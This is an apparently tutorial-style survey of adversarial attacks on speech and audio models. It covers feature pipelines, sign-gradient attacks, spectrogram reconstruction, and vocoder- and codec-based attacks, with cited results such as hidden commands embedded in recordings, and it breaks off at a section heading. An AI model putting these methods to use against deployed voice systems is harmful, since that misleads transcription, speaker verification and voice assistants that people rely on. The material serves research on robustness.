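# Adversarial attacks on speech and audio models: input representations, waveform attacks and choice of task

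## How audio models turn sound into input, and what an attack changes

An adversarial attack on an audio model is a small, computed change to a recording that makes the model give a wrong answer, or one the attacker has picked, while a listener notices little or nothing. Researchers have built such attacks against systems that transcribe speech, recognise speakers and classify sounds or music, using basic methods taken from work on images. Audio adds a complication because the recording usually goes through several signal-processing steps before it reaches the neural network, and these steps vary between systems.

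*Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini's web page of demonstrations, includes two recordings of a person saying "without the dataset the article is useless". Mozilla's implementation of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribes one correctly and the other as "okay google browse to evil dot com". Carlini calls the difference subtle, though a close listener can hear it. The page also has a four-second clip of a Bach cello suite, for which DeepSpeech normally outputs nothing, and an altered copy that it transcribes as "speech can be embedded in music".

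The original recording is a list of numbers, x, and the attack adds a change, δ, to produce the altered file x + δ. This δ is called an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a model that handles x correctly err on x + δ.

### The attacker's goal and knowledge

The "evil dot com" recording comes from a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the output in advance. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the paper behind the demonstrations, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted an attack as successful only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. This weaker goal matters more for speech than Carlini and Wagner thought. They considered it mostly uninteresting because an attacker gains little when a recogniser writes "test sentense" for "test sentence". But the untargeted perturbations in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie,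 Cullen and colleagues, 2026) raise a recogniser's word error rate from 2% to over 35%, which would spoil a transcript for most purposes.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Access to the model's parameters matters most for computing a perturbation, because the attacker can use them to calculate the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each number of the input. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit recordings and read the outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks in between, such as those where the attacker knows how the system turns data into features but doesn't know everything about the model.

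An attacker without access to a model can compute the perturbation on a different model and try it on the target. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, says a perturbation transfers when an input crafted to fool model A also fools model B. The two models need not share an architecture, weights or training data. Attackers commonly train a stand-in on the remote model's answers and attack the stand-in. Unlike two image classifiers, which normally take the same pixels, two audio models may take quite different inputs, so a perturbation may have to remain effective despite a change of representation as well as weights.

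### From pressure samples to cepstral coefficients

The front end turns the waveform into the network's input. Abdullah and colleagues note that image classifiers almost always work on raw pixels, while audio classifiers often take features that experts designed and that stay fixed during training. Stanford University's textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* describes the usual steps.

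Turning sound into model input begins with sampling. A converter measures the microphone's signal at fixed intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second for speech, and rounds each measurement to an integer, often one between −32,768 and 32,767. Both steps lose information. A sampling rate captures frequencies only up to half its own value, so telephone speech at 8,000 samples a second contains nothing above 4,000 Hz, and rounding erases differences smaller than one step. If an attacker saves x + δ in an ordinary sound file, the same rounding removes any part of δ smaller than half a step.

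Speech changes too fast for a single spectrum to describe a sentence, but it stays roughly constant for a few hundredths of a second. The front end therefore cuts the samples into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. It multiplies each frame of L samples by a window that tapers towards the edges, often the Hamming window:

w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46 · cos(2πn/L), for n from 0 to L − 1

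This loses nothing. The window never reaches zero, and the frames overlap. But one altered sample now turns up in two or three frames.

Next comes the discrete Fourier transform of every frame, which for the whole recording makes the short-time Fourier transform. With frames of N samples that start every H samples, frame t has the components

Xₜ(k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(tH + n) · e^(−j2πkn/N), with n running from 0 to N − 1

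Each Xₜ(k) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of one frequency in that frame, and its angle gives the phase, which is where that frequency is in its cycle. The transform is reversible, so this step also loses no information.

The front end loses information when it keeps only the magnitudes |Xₜ(k)|, or their squares, and drops the phases. The resulting table of frames against frequencies is the magnitude spectrogram. For example, flipping the sign of every sample changes the whole waveform but leaves the spectrogram the same. Rebuilding sound from a spectrogram therefore requires getting the phases from somewhere else.

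Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the mel scale puts this into a formula for a frequency f in hertz:

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

On this scale 1,000 Hz lies at 1,000 mel, and the next 1,000 Hz add only another 521. A bank of overlapping triangular filters, with centres equally far apart in mel, collects the energy of each band:

Mₜ(m) = Σₖ Hₘ(k) · |Xₜ(k)|²

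Hₘ(k) rises from zero to one at the centre of filter m and falls back to zero at the centre of the next. (Some systems sum the magnitudes instead of their squares, as in lecture slides from Columbia University.) Summing discards the distribution of energy inside each band, and far more of it at high frequencies than at low ones. With 64 filters between 0 and 11,025 Hz, the highest filter is nearly 1,000 Hz wide. Aalto University's online textbook chapter *The cepstrum, mel-cepstrum and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs)* rebuilds a speech spectrum from 20 mel filters, and the result is accurate at low frequencies but poor above about 6.5 kHz.

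The front end then takes the logarithm, Lₜ(m) = log Mₜ(m). This step is reversible for any positive energy and loses information only near silence, where programs add a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Doubling the energy in a band adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, whether the band was loud or almost silent. A perturbation too weak to noticeably shift the features of a loud vowel can therefore shift those of a pause substantially.

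Many models stop there, with the log mel spectrogram. Others apply one more transform, the discrete cosine transform, across the M filter outputs of each frame:

cₜ(k) = Σₘ Lₜ(m) · cos(πk(2m + 1)/2M), with m running from 0 to M − 1

Neighbouring mel bands tend to rise and fall together, and the cosine transform converts them into roughly uncorrelated coefficients. The low-order coefficients describe the broad humps of the spectrum, and the high-order ones describe its fine ripples. The full set would be reversible, but the front end keeps only about the first dozen, which discards the ripples. In voiced speech the ripples come from the vibration of the vocal folds, so most of the information about pitch is lost. The humps, which reflect the position of the tongue and mouth, are kept. The remaining coefficients are called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. A standard recipe takes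 12 of them plus the frame's energy, then adds the first and second differences over time, for 39 numbers per frame. The differences are computed from neighbouring frames, so they add no new information.

*Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) uses five-second clips of music at 22,050 samples a second. Each frame is 512 samples long, and a new one starts every 256 samples, so a clip has 431 frames with padding at the ends. A frame of 512 real samples has 257 distinct frequencies, 43 Hz apart. The last row of the table applies the standard MFCC recipe, without the differences, to the same frames.

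| Representation of a five-second clip | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 110,250 samples | 110,250 |
| Short-time Fourier transform | 431 × 257, each with magnitude and phase | about 221,000 |
| Magnitude spectrogram | 431 × 257 | 110,767 |
| Mel spectrogram | 431 × 64 | 27,584 |
| MFCCs with energy | 431 × 13 | 5,603 |

The magnitude spectrogram discards phase, yet it has slightly more numbers than the waveform because nearly every sample falls in two overlapping frames. The overlap doubles the count and discarding phase halves it, so the count doesn't show whether information was lost. The mel spectrogram has about a quarter as many numbers as the waveform (27,584 against 110,250). Around any given clip there are therefore at least 82,666 independent directions in which a very small change to the samples leaves the mel spectrogram unchanged, to a first approximation. A network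 that receives only the mel spectrogram cannot respond to such a change, whatever its weights are.

### Networks that take samples directly

A raw-waveform model has no such bottleneck at its input. The widely used speech model wav2vec 2.0 passes the samples through convolutional layers, whereas the Conformer, another speech architecture, starts from mel filterbank energies (Moriya, 2026, *Acoustic features for speech processing*). Each convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring samples. A shift in phase changes that sum, so phase information reaches the later layers, which may learn to use or ignore it.

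Waveform models can also rely on a designed filter bank, as spectrogram models do. Koerich and colleagues compare a spectrogram network with a "raw" waveform network whose first layer is a bank of 32 gammatone filters, each 512 samples long. These filters split the sound into frequency bands and stay fixed during training. Unlike a spectrogram, their output keeps the phase, and it records time much more finely.

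### The sign-gradient attack

Training lowers a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with correct answer y, by adjusting θ. An attack leaves θ alone and adjusts x. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

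The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each number in the input, which direction raises the loss. FGSM moves every number by the same small amount ε in that direction, so it needs a single pass of gradient computation. For a targeted attack, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives it, the attacker puts the desired answer t in place of y and goes downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

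Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes to the input can have a large effect on the output. If the model computes a weighted sum of n inputs with weights of average size m, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. For a clip of 110,250 samples, with ε = 0.001 and every weight of size 0.01, the sum moves by 1.1. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.003. A perturbation can therefore defeat a model that is robust to ordinary noise of equal strength. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply.

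One step relies on a gradient that is exact only at the starting point. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeat it with a smaller step α, and compute the gradient afresh each time:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₙ, y)))

The clipping keeps every number within ε of its original value and inside the valid range, which for 16-bit audio is the range of integers given above. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level out of 255 and took twenty steps when ε was 16. Neither the single-step attack nor the iterated one, called the basic iterative method (BIM), is guaranteed to cause an error, but they found that BIM makes finer changes and, at small ε, fools an image classifier more often.

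In these formulas, x can be either the samples or the features. An attacker who takes x to be the spectrogram needs only the network's gradient, but the result is an altered spectrogram, which still has to be converted to sound. An attacker who takes x to be the waveform must also use the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the logarithm, the filters and the Fourier transform. Carlini and Wagner did this for DeepSpeech, whose front end computes MFCCs, and so obtained a playable recording.

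### Measuring the size of a perturbation

The ε in FGSM limits the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single sample. By itself this number means little, since a change of 100 units is large in a whisper and small in a shout. Carlini and Wagner put it in relation to the recording's own peak, in decibels:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(maxᵢ |δᵢ| / maxᵢ |xᵢ|)

More negative values mean quieter perturbations. Their attacks averaged −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about 3% of the recording's, and they liken the gap to that between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Xie and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares total energies, and on which higher values mean quieter perturbations:

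SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σᵢ xᵢ² / Σᵢ δᵢ²)

Suppose a recording has a peak of 10,000 and a root-mean-square level of 2,000, both in 16-bit units, and one FGSM step changes every sample by 100. The perturbation has a maximum norm of 100, its peak is −40 dB relative to the recording's peak, and the SNR is 26 dB. If only one hundredth of the samples changed by the same amount, the maximum norm and relative level would stay the same, but the SNR would rise to 46 dB.

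Neither figure shows which perturbation a listener would notice first. The short burst may be heard as a click if it falls in a pause, while loud speech can mask parts of the longer perturbation. Xie and colleagues prefer the SNR because the ear responds more to energy than to single samples. They compute it only over the stretch that contains the perturbation, so that the rest of a long recording doesn't inflate the SNR of a short burst. But the SNR weights all frequencies equally, whereas sounds of equal power seem louder to the ear in some frequency ranges than in others. A threshold such as the 20 dB that Xie and colleagues require, at which the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, therefore helps compare attacks but doesn't show that people fail to hear them. Koerich and colleagues take SNRs of 15 to 17 dB in another group's attacks as a sign that listeners would easily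 notice the perturbations.

A limit on the size of a change in one representation also has no fixed equivalent in another. The logarithm alone is enough to cause this, because the same change to the samples can have a negligible effect on the features of a loud frame and a large effect on those of a quiet one.

### The tasks under attack

What counts as an error depends on the model's job. Transcription, or speech recognition, turns speech into a string of words. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, give the usual measure, the word error rate, as

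WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words actually spoken. In the "evil dot com" example all seven words are wrong and the rate is 100%, but seven words of gibberish would score the same, so the WER cannot register whether a targeted attack reached its target.

Keyword spotting listens for a few fixed words, such as the phrase that wakes a voice assistant. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, while speaker identification picks one person from a known group. Spoofing detection separates live human speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech, and often protects a verification system. Sound and music classification assigns a clip to a category, such as a dog's bark or a musical genre. Music identification matches an excerpt against a database of known recordings, usually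 using a compact fingerprint of the sound.

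## Perturbing the features and rebuilding the sound

A spectrogram is like a greyscale image, with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as brightness, so an attacker can apply image attack methods to it unchanged. But a system that accepts recordings computes its own features, so the attacker must convert the altered spectrogram into audio samples, from which the system computes a new spectrogram.

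Let S denote the original table, S + Δ the altered one, and S′ the one computed from the rebuilt sound. The attacker designs S + Δ, but the network receives S′. If the two differ too much, an attack that works when the network is given S + Δ directly fails as a recording.

### Why an altered table may match no sound

Rebuilding the sound is difficult partly because the attacker has to fill in what the front end discards. A magnitude spectrogram lacks the phases, and a mel spectrogram also lacks the division of energy within each band. In the music clips of Koerich and colleagues, for example, each frame has 64 band energies from which to estimate 257 magnitudes. *WaveGuard* (2021), a defence that rebuilds audio from mel spectrograms, estimates the magnitudes with an approximate inverse of the matrix of filter weights, and then estimates the phases. With MFCCs, the attacker also has to get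 most of the pitch from elsewhere.

The detail that MFCCs discard doesn't affect a network that receives only MFCCs, but a listener may hear that it has changed. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, object that attacks on MFCCs lose information about the original recording, which limits the space an attacker can search. Two waveforms with identical MFCCs can sound quite different, and an attacker who works only on the coefficients cannot choose the one closer to the original.

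Overlapping frames cause a separate problem, with or without phases in the table. At 16,000 samples a second, a 25-millisecond frame has 400 samples and 201 distinct frequencies, and a new frame starts every 160 samples. The table therefore gains 201 magnitudes for every 160 new samples, so at least a fifth of the independent directions in which an attacker could change it lead to tables that no signal produces. If the table includes phases, it gains 400 real numbers for the same 160 samples, and the share rises to three fifths. Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008), in *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, call a set of complex numbers a consistent spectrogram if it is the short-time Fourier transform of a real signal.

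AudioLabs' teaching notebook *Signal Reconstruction* takes a sine wave with a spike in the middle, cuts it into three overlapping frames, and sets the whole middle frame of the spectrogram to zero. It then rebuilds the sound and computes the spectrogram again. The middle frame is no longer zero, because it shares samples with its neighbours and their content reappears in it. A perturbation that alters one frame but not the next would smear in the same way.

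### Reusing and estimating the phase

The simplest way to supply the missing phases is to save those of the original recording and combine them with the altered magnitudes. Koerich and colleagues did this for their ordinary spectrograms but had to estimate the phases for the mel-based ones. Reusing the phases saves work and keeps the new waveform close to the old one, which similar magnitudes alone don't guarantee. For example, a recording and its sign-flipped copy have the same magnitudes, but they differ by twice the recording itself, which gives an SNR of −6 dB.

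The old phases rarely fit the new magnitudes exactly, and sometimes there are no old phases to reuse. The usual method for estimating them is the Griffin–Lim algorithm, from 1984. It starts from a table of target magnitudes Aₜ(k) and a first guess at the phases φₜ(k), which can be random, and repeats four steps:

1. Attach the current phases to the target magnitudes: Yₜ(k) = Aₜ(k) · e^(jφₜ(k)).
2. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to each frame, which gives short pieces of sound vₜ, and combine the pieces where they overlap: x(n) = Σₜ w(n − tH) · vₜ(n − tH) / Σₜ w(n − tH)².
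3. Compute the short-time Fourier transform of x. Its magnitudes will generally differ from the target.
4. Keep the new phases, discard the new magnitudes and return to the first step.

The formula in the second step gives the signal whose transform is closest to Y in squared error, as AudioLabs explains. The procedure therefore alternates between tables with the right magnitudes and tables that are transforms of an actual signal. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* explains that this can recover phases from magnitudes alone because neighbouring frames share samples and the window spreads each frequency into the ones beside it, so the table's entries contain overlapping information. Each conversion to sound and back uses that redundancy to make the phases more consistent with one another.

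According to *GLA-Grad++* (2025), which uses the algorithm to guide a speech synthesiser, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum of the distance between the target table and the rebuilt sound's table. In Aalto University's demonstrations, it recovers a high-pitched sine wave decently but gets stuck on a low-pitched one. After 32 rounds on real speech, the overall quality is good, but the distortion is fairly easy to hear. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) says that for an artificially created table, the algorithm may never produce high-quality sound, however long it runs. An adversarial table is artificial, although it is close to a real one.

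More rounds of Griffin–Lim can even harm an attack. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Lₚ clipping*, computed the gradient on the waveform, reshaped the spectrogram of the resulting perturbation to make it harder to hear, and used Griffin–Lim to turn it back into samples. They tried one, two, four and eight rounds on 100 speech recordings, with 50 target phrases for each. With one or two rounds, every attack on DeepSpeech produced its target phrase. With eight, success fell by about half, and the attack needed eleven times as many steps as with one. The researchers heard no improvement in the sound from the extra rounds.

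Abdullah and colleagues think that repeated rounds of Griffin–Lim discard the finer parts of the perturbation. Phase may also contribute. A perturbation works because its samples line up with the gradient, and each further round replaces more of the phases that produced that alignment. In either case, an attacker wants a valid sound that stays close to both the designed table and the gradient, and these aims can conflict.

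### The attack on music classifiers

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, made the projection onto valid spectrograms part of the attack itself. They trained networks to recognise genres from magnitude spectrograms, using frames of 1,024 samples (46 milliseconds) that started every 512 samples. One type of network classified each frame separately, and the other, a convolutional network, classified 100 frames at a time (about 2.35 seconds). Each system averaged its network's probabilities over the excerpt, chose the genre with the highest average, and used that average as its confidence.

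The attacker wants a table with a low loss for some chosen genre, within a limit on how far it may move from the original. Each round begins with a gradient step on the magnitudes, after which any negative entries become zero. The algorithm then attaches the phases of the original recording, converts the result to sound, and computes its spectrogram again. This is one pass of Griffin–Lim, and Kereliuk and colleagues found one pass enough. If the resulting table W lies too far from the original table X, the algorithm blends the two:

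X_new = (W + νX) / (1 + ν)

The number ν is just large enough to bring the change back to the limit. The loop ends when the system's confidence in the chosen genre reaches the required level, or after 100 rounds. The loop checks this confidence on a blend of two valid magnitude tables. Such a blend isn't always valid, so a small mismatch with the real sound can remain.

Kereliuk and colleagues express the limit as an SNR, but compute it from the spectrograms instead of the waveforms. The spectrogram and waveform SNRs should be close if the original phases are reused, but could be far apart if the phases are newly estimated, as the sign-flip example shows.

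The tests used two music collections with ten genres each. GTZAN has 1,000 excerpts of 30 seconds, and the Latin Music Database (LMD) has 3,229 tracks, and the researchers used the first 30 seconds of each track. They removed faulty and duplicate files from GTZAN, and in both collections they kept each artist's recordings within one of the training, validation and test sets. On GTZAN, the best system scored 81% when artists could appear in both the training and test sets, and 49% after these changes.

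In the first three rows of the table below, the attacker picks one of the ten genres at random for each recording, so even a perfect attack would leave an accuracy of about 0.10. In the last two rows, the attacker always aims for a wrong genre. The GTZAN system is a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that takes the internal activations of the frame-by-frame network as input. The attack used only the network's gradient and did not account for the forest.

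| System | Confidence required | SNR limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, GTZAN | 0.9 | 15 dB | 0.49 | chance level | 23.0 dB |
| Convolutional, LMD | 0.9 | 15 dB | 0.63 | 0.41 | 15.8 dB |
| Convolutional, LMD | 0.5 | none in practice | 0.63 | 0.28 | 11.2 dB |
| Frame by frame, LMD | 0.5 | none in practice | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
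| Convolutional, LMD | 0.5 | none in practice | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |

Both kinds of network score 0.63 on clean LMD recordings, but they differ greatly under attack. The frame-by-frame network fails almost completely at a mean SNR of 37.8 dB, while the convolutional network still classifies a fifth of the recordings correctly when the changes are 28 dB stronger. Kereliuk and colleagues could not yet explain this difference.

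Kereliuk and colleagues also tried to make the GTZAN system assign each of ten songs to all ten genres. They succeeded in all cases but one, at an average SNR of 34.5 dB for a confidence of 0.5 and 26.8 dB for 0.9. Listeners can hear the perturbations, which the researchers call very minor, but the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stay the same. The low and middle frequencies hardly change. In one example, the system labels the finale of a Mozart symphony as reggae mainly because of changes at high frequencies, which suggests that the network depends heavily on energy there. Like the fall in accuracy after the clean-up, this suggests that the networks use incidental properties of recordings.

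### Replacing the inverse with a vocoder

Griffin–Lim has no model of speech, so it accepts any consistent table, even if the resulting sound is unlike anything a person would say. A neural vocoder, by contrast, is a network trained to turn features into natural-sounding speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the last stage of an attack on speech recognisers.

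Their features come from WavLM-Large, a network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, whose output describes the sounds and the speaker in each short frame. The attack adds a perturbation δ to these features, and the vocoder HiFi-GAN produces the recording:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

Here E is the feature network and V the vocoder, and both stay fixed. The attack looks for the δ that minimises

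log p(y | x_adv) + λ · P(δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

The first term is the log-probability that Whisper-small, a publicly available recogniser, assigns to the correct transcript y. The second is a penalty P, with weight λ = 1, which rises when the features vary more from frame to frame than in the original, or when the new recording has a larger share of its energy above 6,000 Hz. The constraint limits the perturbation to a tenth of the size of the features. The gradient passes back through Whisper and the vocoder to δ. Fifty steps take about ten seconds per utterance.

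This objective doesn't limit the change to the waveform. Even with δ = 0, the vocoder returns a new rendering of the sentence, whose samples can differ greatly from the original. The attack therefore falls outside the strict definition of a small δ added to x, and an SNR would not be very informative. Resynthesis alone could also cause errors, so Liao and colleagues ran the procedure without the attack term. The word error rate was 6.6%, against 4.75% for the original recordings and 75.4% for the full attack.

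On Whisper-small, the model that supplied the gradients, two other attacks are stronger than the vocoder attack. VMI-FGSM, a variant of the iterated sign-gradient attack designed to transfer better, changes the samples directly and reaches a word error rate of 78.8%, and a fixed burst of noise placed before the speech reaches 99.5%. The vocoder attack has the advantage on other models. Its recordings give a word error rate of 53.0% on Whisper-large, and 39.8% and 42.1% on two recognisers of a different design, built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Averaged over the models to which Liao and colleagues transferred the attack, its word error rate is 26.6 points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack. On versions of Whisper-small trained to resist attacks on the waveform, VMI-FGSM drops to between 30% and 39%, while the vocoder attack stays between 67% and 71%. The pattern is similar in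 Mandarin, where the average gain on such models is 31.3 points in character error rate.

Comparisons between different kinds of attack depend on how strong each one is allowed to be. Liao and colleagues used the most effective settings for each attack that still scored at least 2.5 on a five-point scale from all three programs used to predict listeners' ratings. VMI-FGSM scored just above 2.5 on two of the three, so it could hardly have been made stronger, and it sounded worse than the vocoder attack. The settings selected for ordinary iterated gradient descent used the largest perturbation in the search range and still scored between 2.8 and 3.3, so a wider search might have made it more effective.

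Liao and colleagues attribute the transfer to features that many recognisers share, but their results only partly support this. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 learn from unlabelled speech much as WavLM does, yet the attack is weaker on them than on Whisper-large, which belongs to the same family as the model used for the gradients. The experiments use one feature network and one vocoder, so they don't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the resynthesis.

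The output sounds close to natural speech. It scores 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59 on the three programs, against 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76 for the originals. Ten volunteers also compared 100 pairs of clean and altered clips, and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. They found no significant distortion in 92% of the altered clips they heard alone. Their transcripts had a word error rate of 5.47%. The panel is small, but this low error rate is still good evidence that people could follow speech that Whisper-small got mostly wrong.

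### Searching the latent codes of an audio codec

A neural audio codec compresses sound with an encoder network and restores it with a decoder network. In between, the codec replaces each vector of the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a fixed list, a step that has no useful gradient. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) therefore change the encoder's continuous output, called the latent, before the replacement. They use the Descript Audio Codec, which handles many kinds of sound, so the attack isn't restricted to speech.

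They also move the work to an earlier stage. Where the vocoder attack runs 50 optimisation steps for every recording, Bhattacharya and colleagues train a generator network once, with white-box access to the model under attack. The generator takes the latent z and a target and produces the perturbation in a single pass. Its training loss is

L = L_adv + λ₁ · L_margin + λ₂ · ‖δ_z‖ / B

where B is the number of recordings in a training batch. For a sound classifier, L_adv is low when the model chooses the target class, and L_margin requires the target to beat every other class by a set amount. For speaker verification, the two terms pull the model's voice representation towards the target speaker and away from the original one. The last term discourages large changes to the latent. Hard limits also apply, since the generator may move no entry of the latent by more than 2, and the result must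 lie between −5 and 5.

The next table gives success rates in per cent. The last column gives the best targeted result among the waveform attacks that Bhattacharya and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Task and model | Clean accuracy | Untargeted | Targeted | Best waveform attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands, Audio Spectrogram Transformer | 98.4 | 96.6 | 77.7 | 93.6 |
| City sounds, CNN14 | 86.2 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
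| Urban scenes, CNN14 | 76.7 | 100 | 94.1 | 96.7 |
| Speaker verification, ECAPA-TDNN | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 82.6 |

The attack takes between 3.5 and 6.7 milliseconds per recording, against 6 to 66 seconds for the optimisation attack of Carlini and Wagner. The success rates are much harder to interpret, because Bhattacharya and colleagues report no listening test, quality score or SNR. An untargeted attack would also succeed if the decoder produced noise. A targeted attack on speaker verification would succeed if the output sounded like the target speaker, which would be voice conversion. Limits of 2 and 5 on the latent don't exclude either outcome. They also report no control in which the recordings pass through the codec unaltered, like the one that gave 6.6% for the vocoder attack.

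The simpler attacks in the comparison were also more tightly constrained. The sign-gradient methods could change no sample by more than 0.01, while the codec attack had no limit on the waveform. The iterated version used steps as large as the whole limit, which removes much of the benefit of taking several. The targeted comparisons with the other generators and with Carlini and Wagner's method are more informative. In those, the codec attack did better on two tasks and worse on two.

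### Fewer variables, or better ones

Perturbing features can give an attack fewer values to search over than perturbing the waveform, as with MFCCs. The two attacks from 2026 don't have this advantage, although Bhattacharya and colleagues describe their latent space as lower-dimensional. WavLM-Large produces 1,024 values every 20 milliseconds, or 51,200 per second, compared with 16,000 waveform samples per second. The codec produces only one vector for every 320 samples, but each vector has 1,024 components, so it also has more values than the waveform.

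The advantage of these attacks must come from the decoder. A change to one feature moves hundreds of samples together, in a pattern that the decoder learned from real recordings. This helps explain why the vocoder attack gets past models trained against small, independent changes to samples. One of Liao and colleagues' tests also suggests that natural sound and attack strength can go together. When they removed the penalty on jumpy features and high frequencies, the recordings sounded worse and the attack was weaker, with a lower word error rate. They think the penalty steers the search towards features that the vocoder can render properly.

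A learned decoder also reduces the risk of an attack that exists only in the features and not as sound. Older work doesn't always rule this out. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a recogniser that takes spectrograms, using a loss designed to follow the word error rate more closely than the usual training loss. At their smallest perturbation, the usual loss raised the error rate from 12% to 20%, and their own loss raised it to about 46%. They don't explain how they turned altered spectrograms into audio, or whether they measured these error rates on the spectrograms or on rebuilt sound. Some of their attacks certainly existed as sound, because about 100 people listened to 100 examples and could distinguish only 53.73% of them from the originals, where guessing would give 50%. They also played altered clips to a phone, and Google Voice transcribed them badly.

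In the vocoder and codec attacks, the loss depends on the decoded waveform, so the optimisation cannot succeed on features that correspond to no sound. Liao and colleagues also played 100 adversarial utterances through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate on these recordings was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech treated in the same way.

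## Perturbing the waveform directly

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the waveform samples and change the samples directly, without having to rebuild sound from altered features.

### Carrying the gradient back to the samples

The front end is a composition of functions, so by the chain rule its derivative is the product of the derivatives of its steps. In a model that takes MFCCs, backpropagation through the network gives ∂J/∂cₜ(k), the effect of each coefficient on the loss. Four more steps, in the reverse order of the front end, give the gradient with respect to the samples. Pₜ(k) is the power |Xₜ(k)|².

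1. Cosine transform: ∂J/∂Lₜ(m) = Σₖ ∂J/∂cₜ(k) · cos(πk(2m + 1)/2M)
2. Logarithm: ∂J/∂Mₜ(m) = ∂J/∂Lₜ(m) / Mₜ(m)
3. Mel filters: ∂J/∂Pₜ(k) = Σₘ Hₘ(k) · ∂J/∂Mₜ(m)
4. Fourier transform and window: multiply each ∂J/∂Pₜ(k) by the derivative of that power with respect to the sample, and add up the results over all frequencies and over every frame that contains the sample.

The derivative needed in the fourth step is

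∂Pₜ(k)/∂x(tH + n) = 2 · w(n) · |Xₜ(k)| · cos(2πkn/N + φₜ(k))

where φₜ(k) is the phase of Xₜ(k). As n runs through the frame, this formula traces a tapered wave at the frequency of bin k, in step with the component that the recording already has there. The gradient therefore comes with phases attached. The network never receives them, but the attacker has the recording and can compute them, so there is nothing to invert or estimate.

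For example, the unwindowed four-sample frame [1, 0, −1, 0] has the component X(1) = 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 2 at frequency bin 1, so its power there is 4 and its phase is zero. The gradient formula gives 2 · 2 · cos(πn/2), which is [4, 0, −4, 0]. A sign step of 0.1 in the direction that increases the power changes the frame to [1.1, 0, −1.1, 0], which raises X(1) to 2.2 and the power to 4.84. The linear estimate from the gradient is 4 + 0.1 · 4 + 0.1 · 4 = 4.8, which is 0.04 too low because it omits the squared term.

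The logarithm makes quiet frames more sensitive. The gradient of the log power is [1, 0, −1, 0] for this frame, but [100, 0, −100, 0] for the same frame at a hundredth of the amplitude. In a frame of exact digital silence, however, every |Xₜ(k)| is zero and the gradient is too, so the attacker has to add a little noise to get a nonzero gradient.

Every step listed above has a derivative, but in January 2018 *Did you hear that?* (2018) described the spectrogram and MFCC layers as "not differentiable". It attacked a spoken-command recogniser with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. The practical obstacle was software, since a neural-network library can only differentiate through operations that it carries out itself. For their attack on DeepSpeech, also published that January, Carlini and Wagner reimplemented the MFCC computation in TensorFlow "so that we can differentiate through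 it", as a comment in Carlini's released code puts it. Later that year, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) gave the derivatives step by step for another recogniser and joined that recogniser's front end to its network without changing its accuracy. Both PyTorch and TensorFlow now come with differentiable Fourier transforms for audio, according to *nnAudio 2* (2026).

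### A loss for whole phrases

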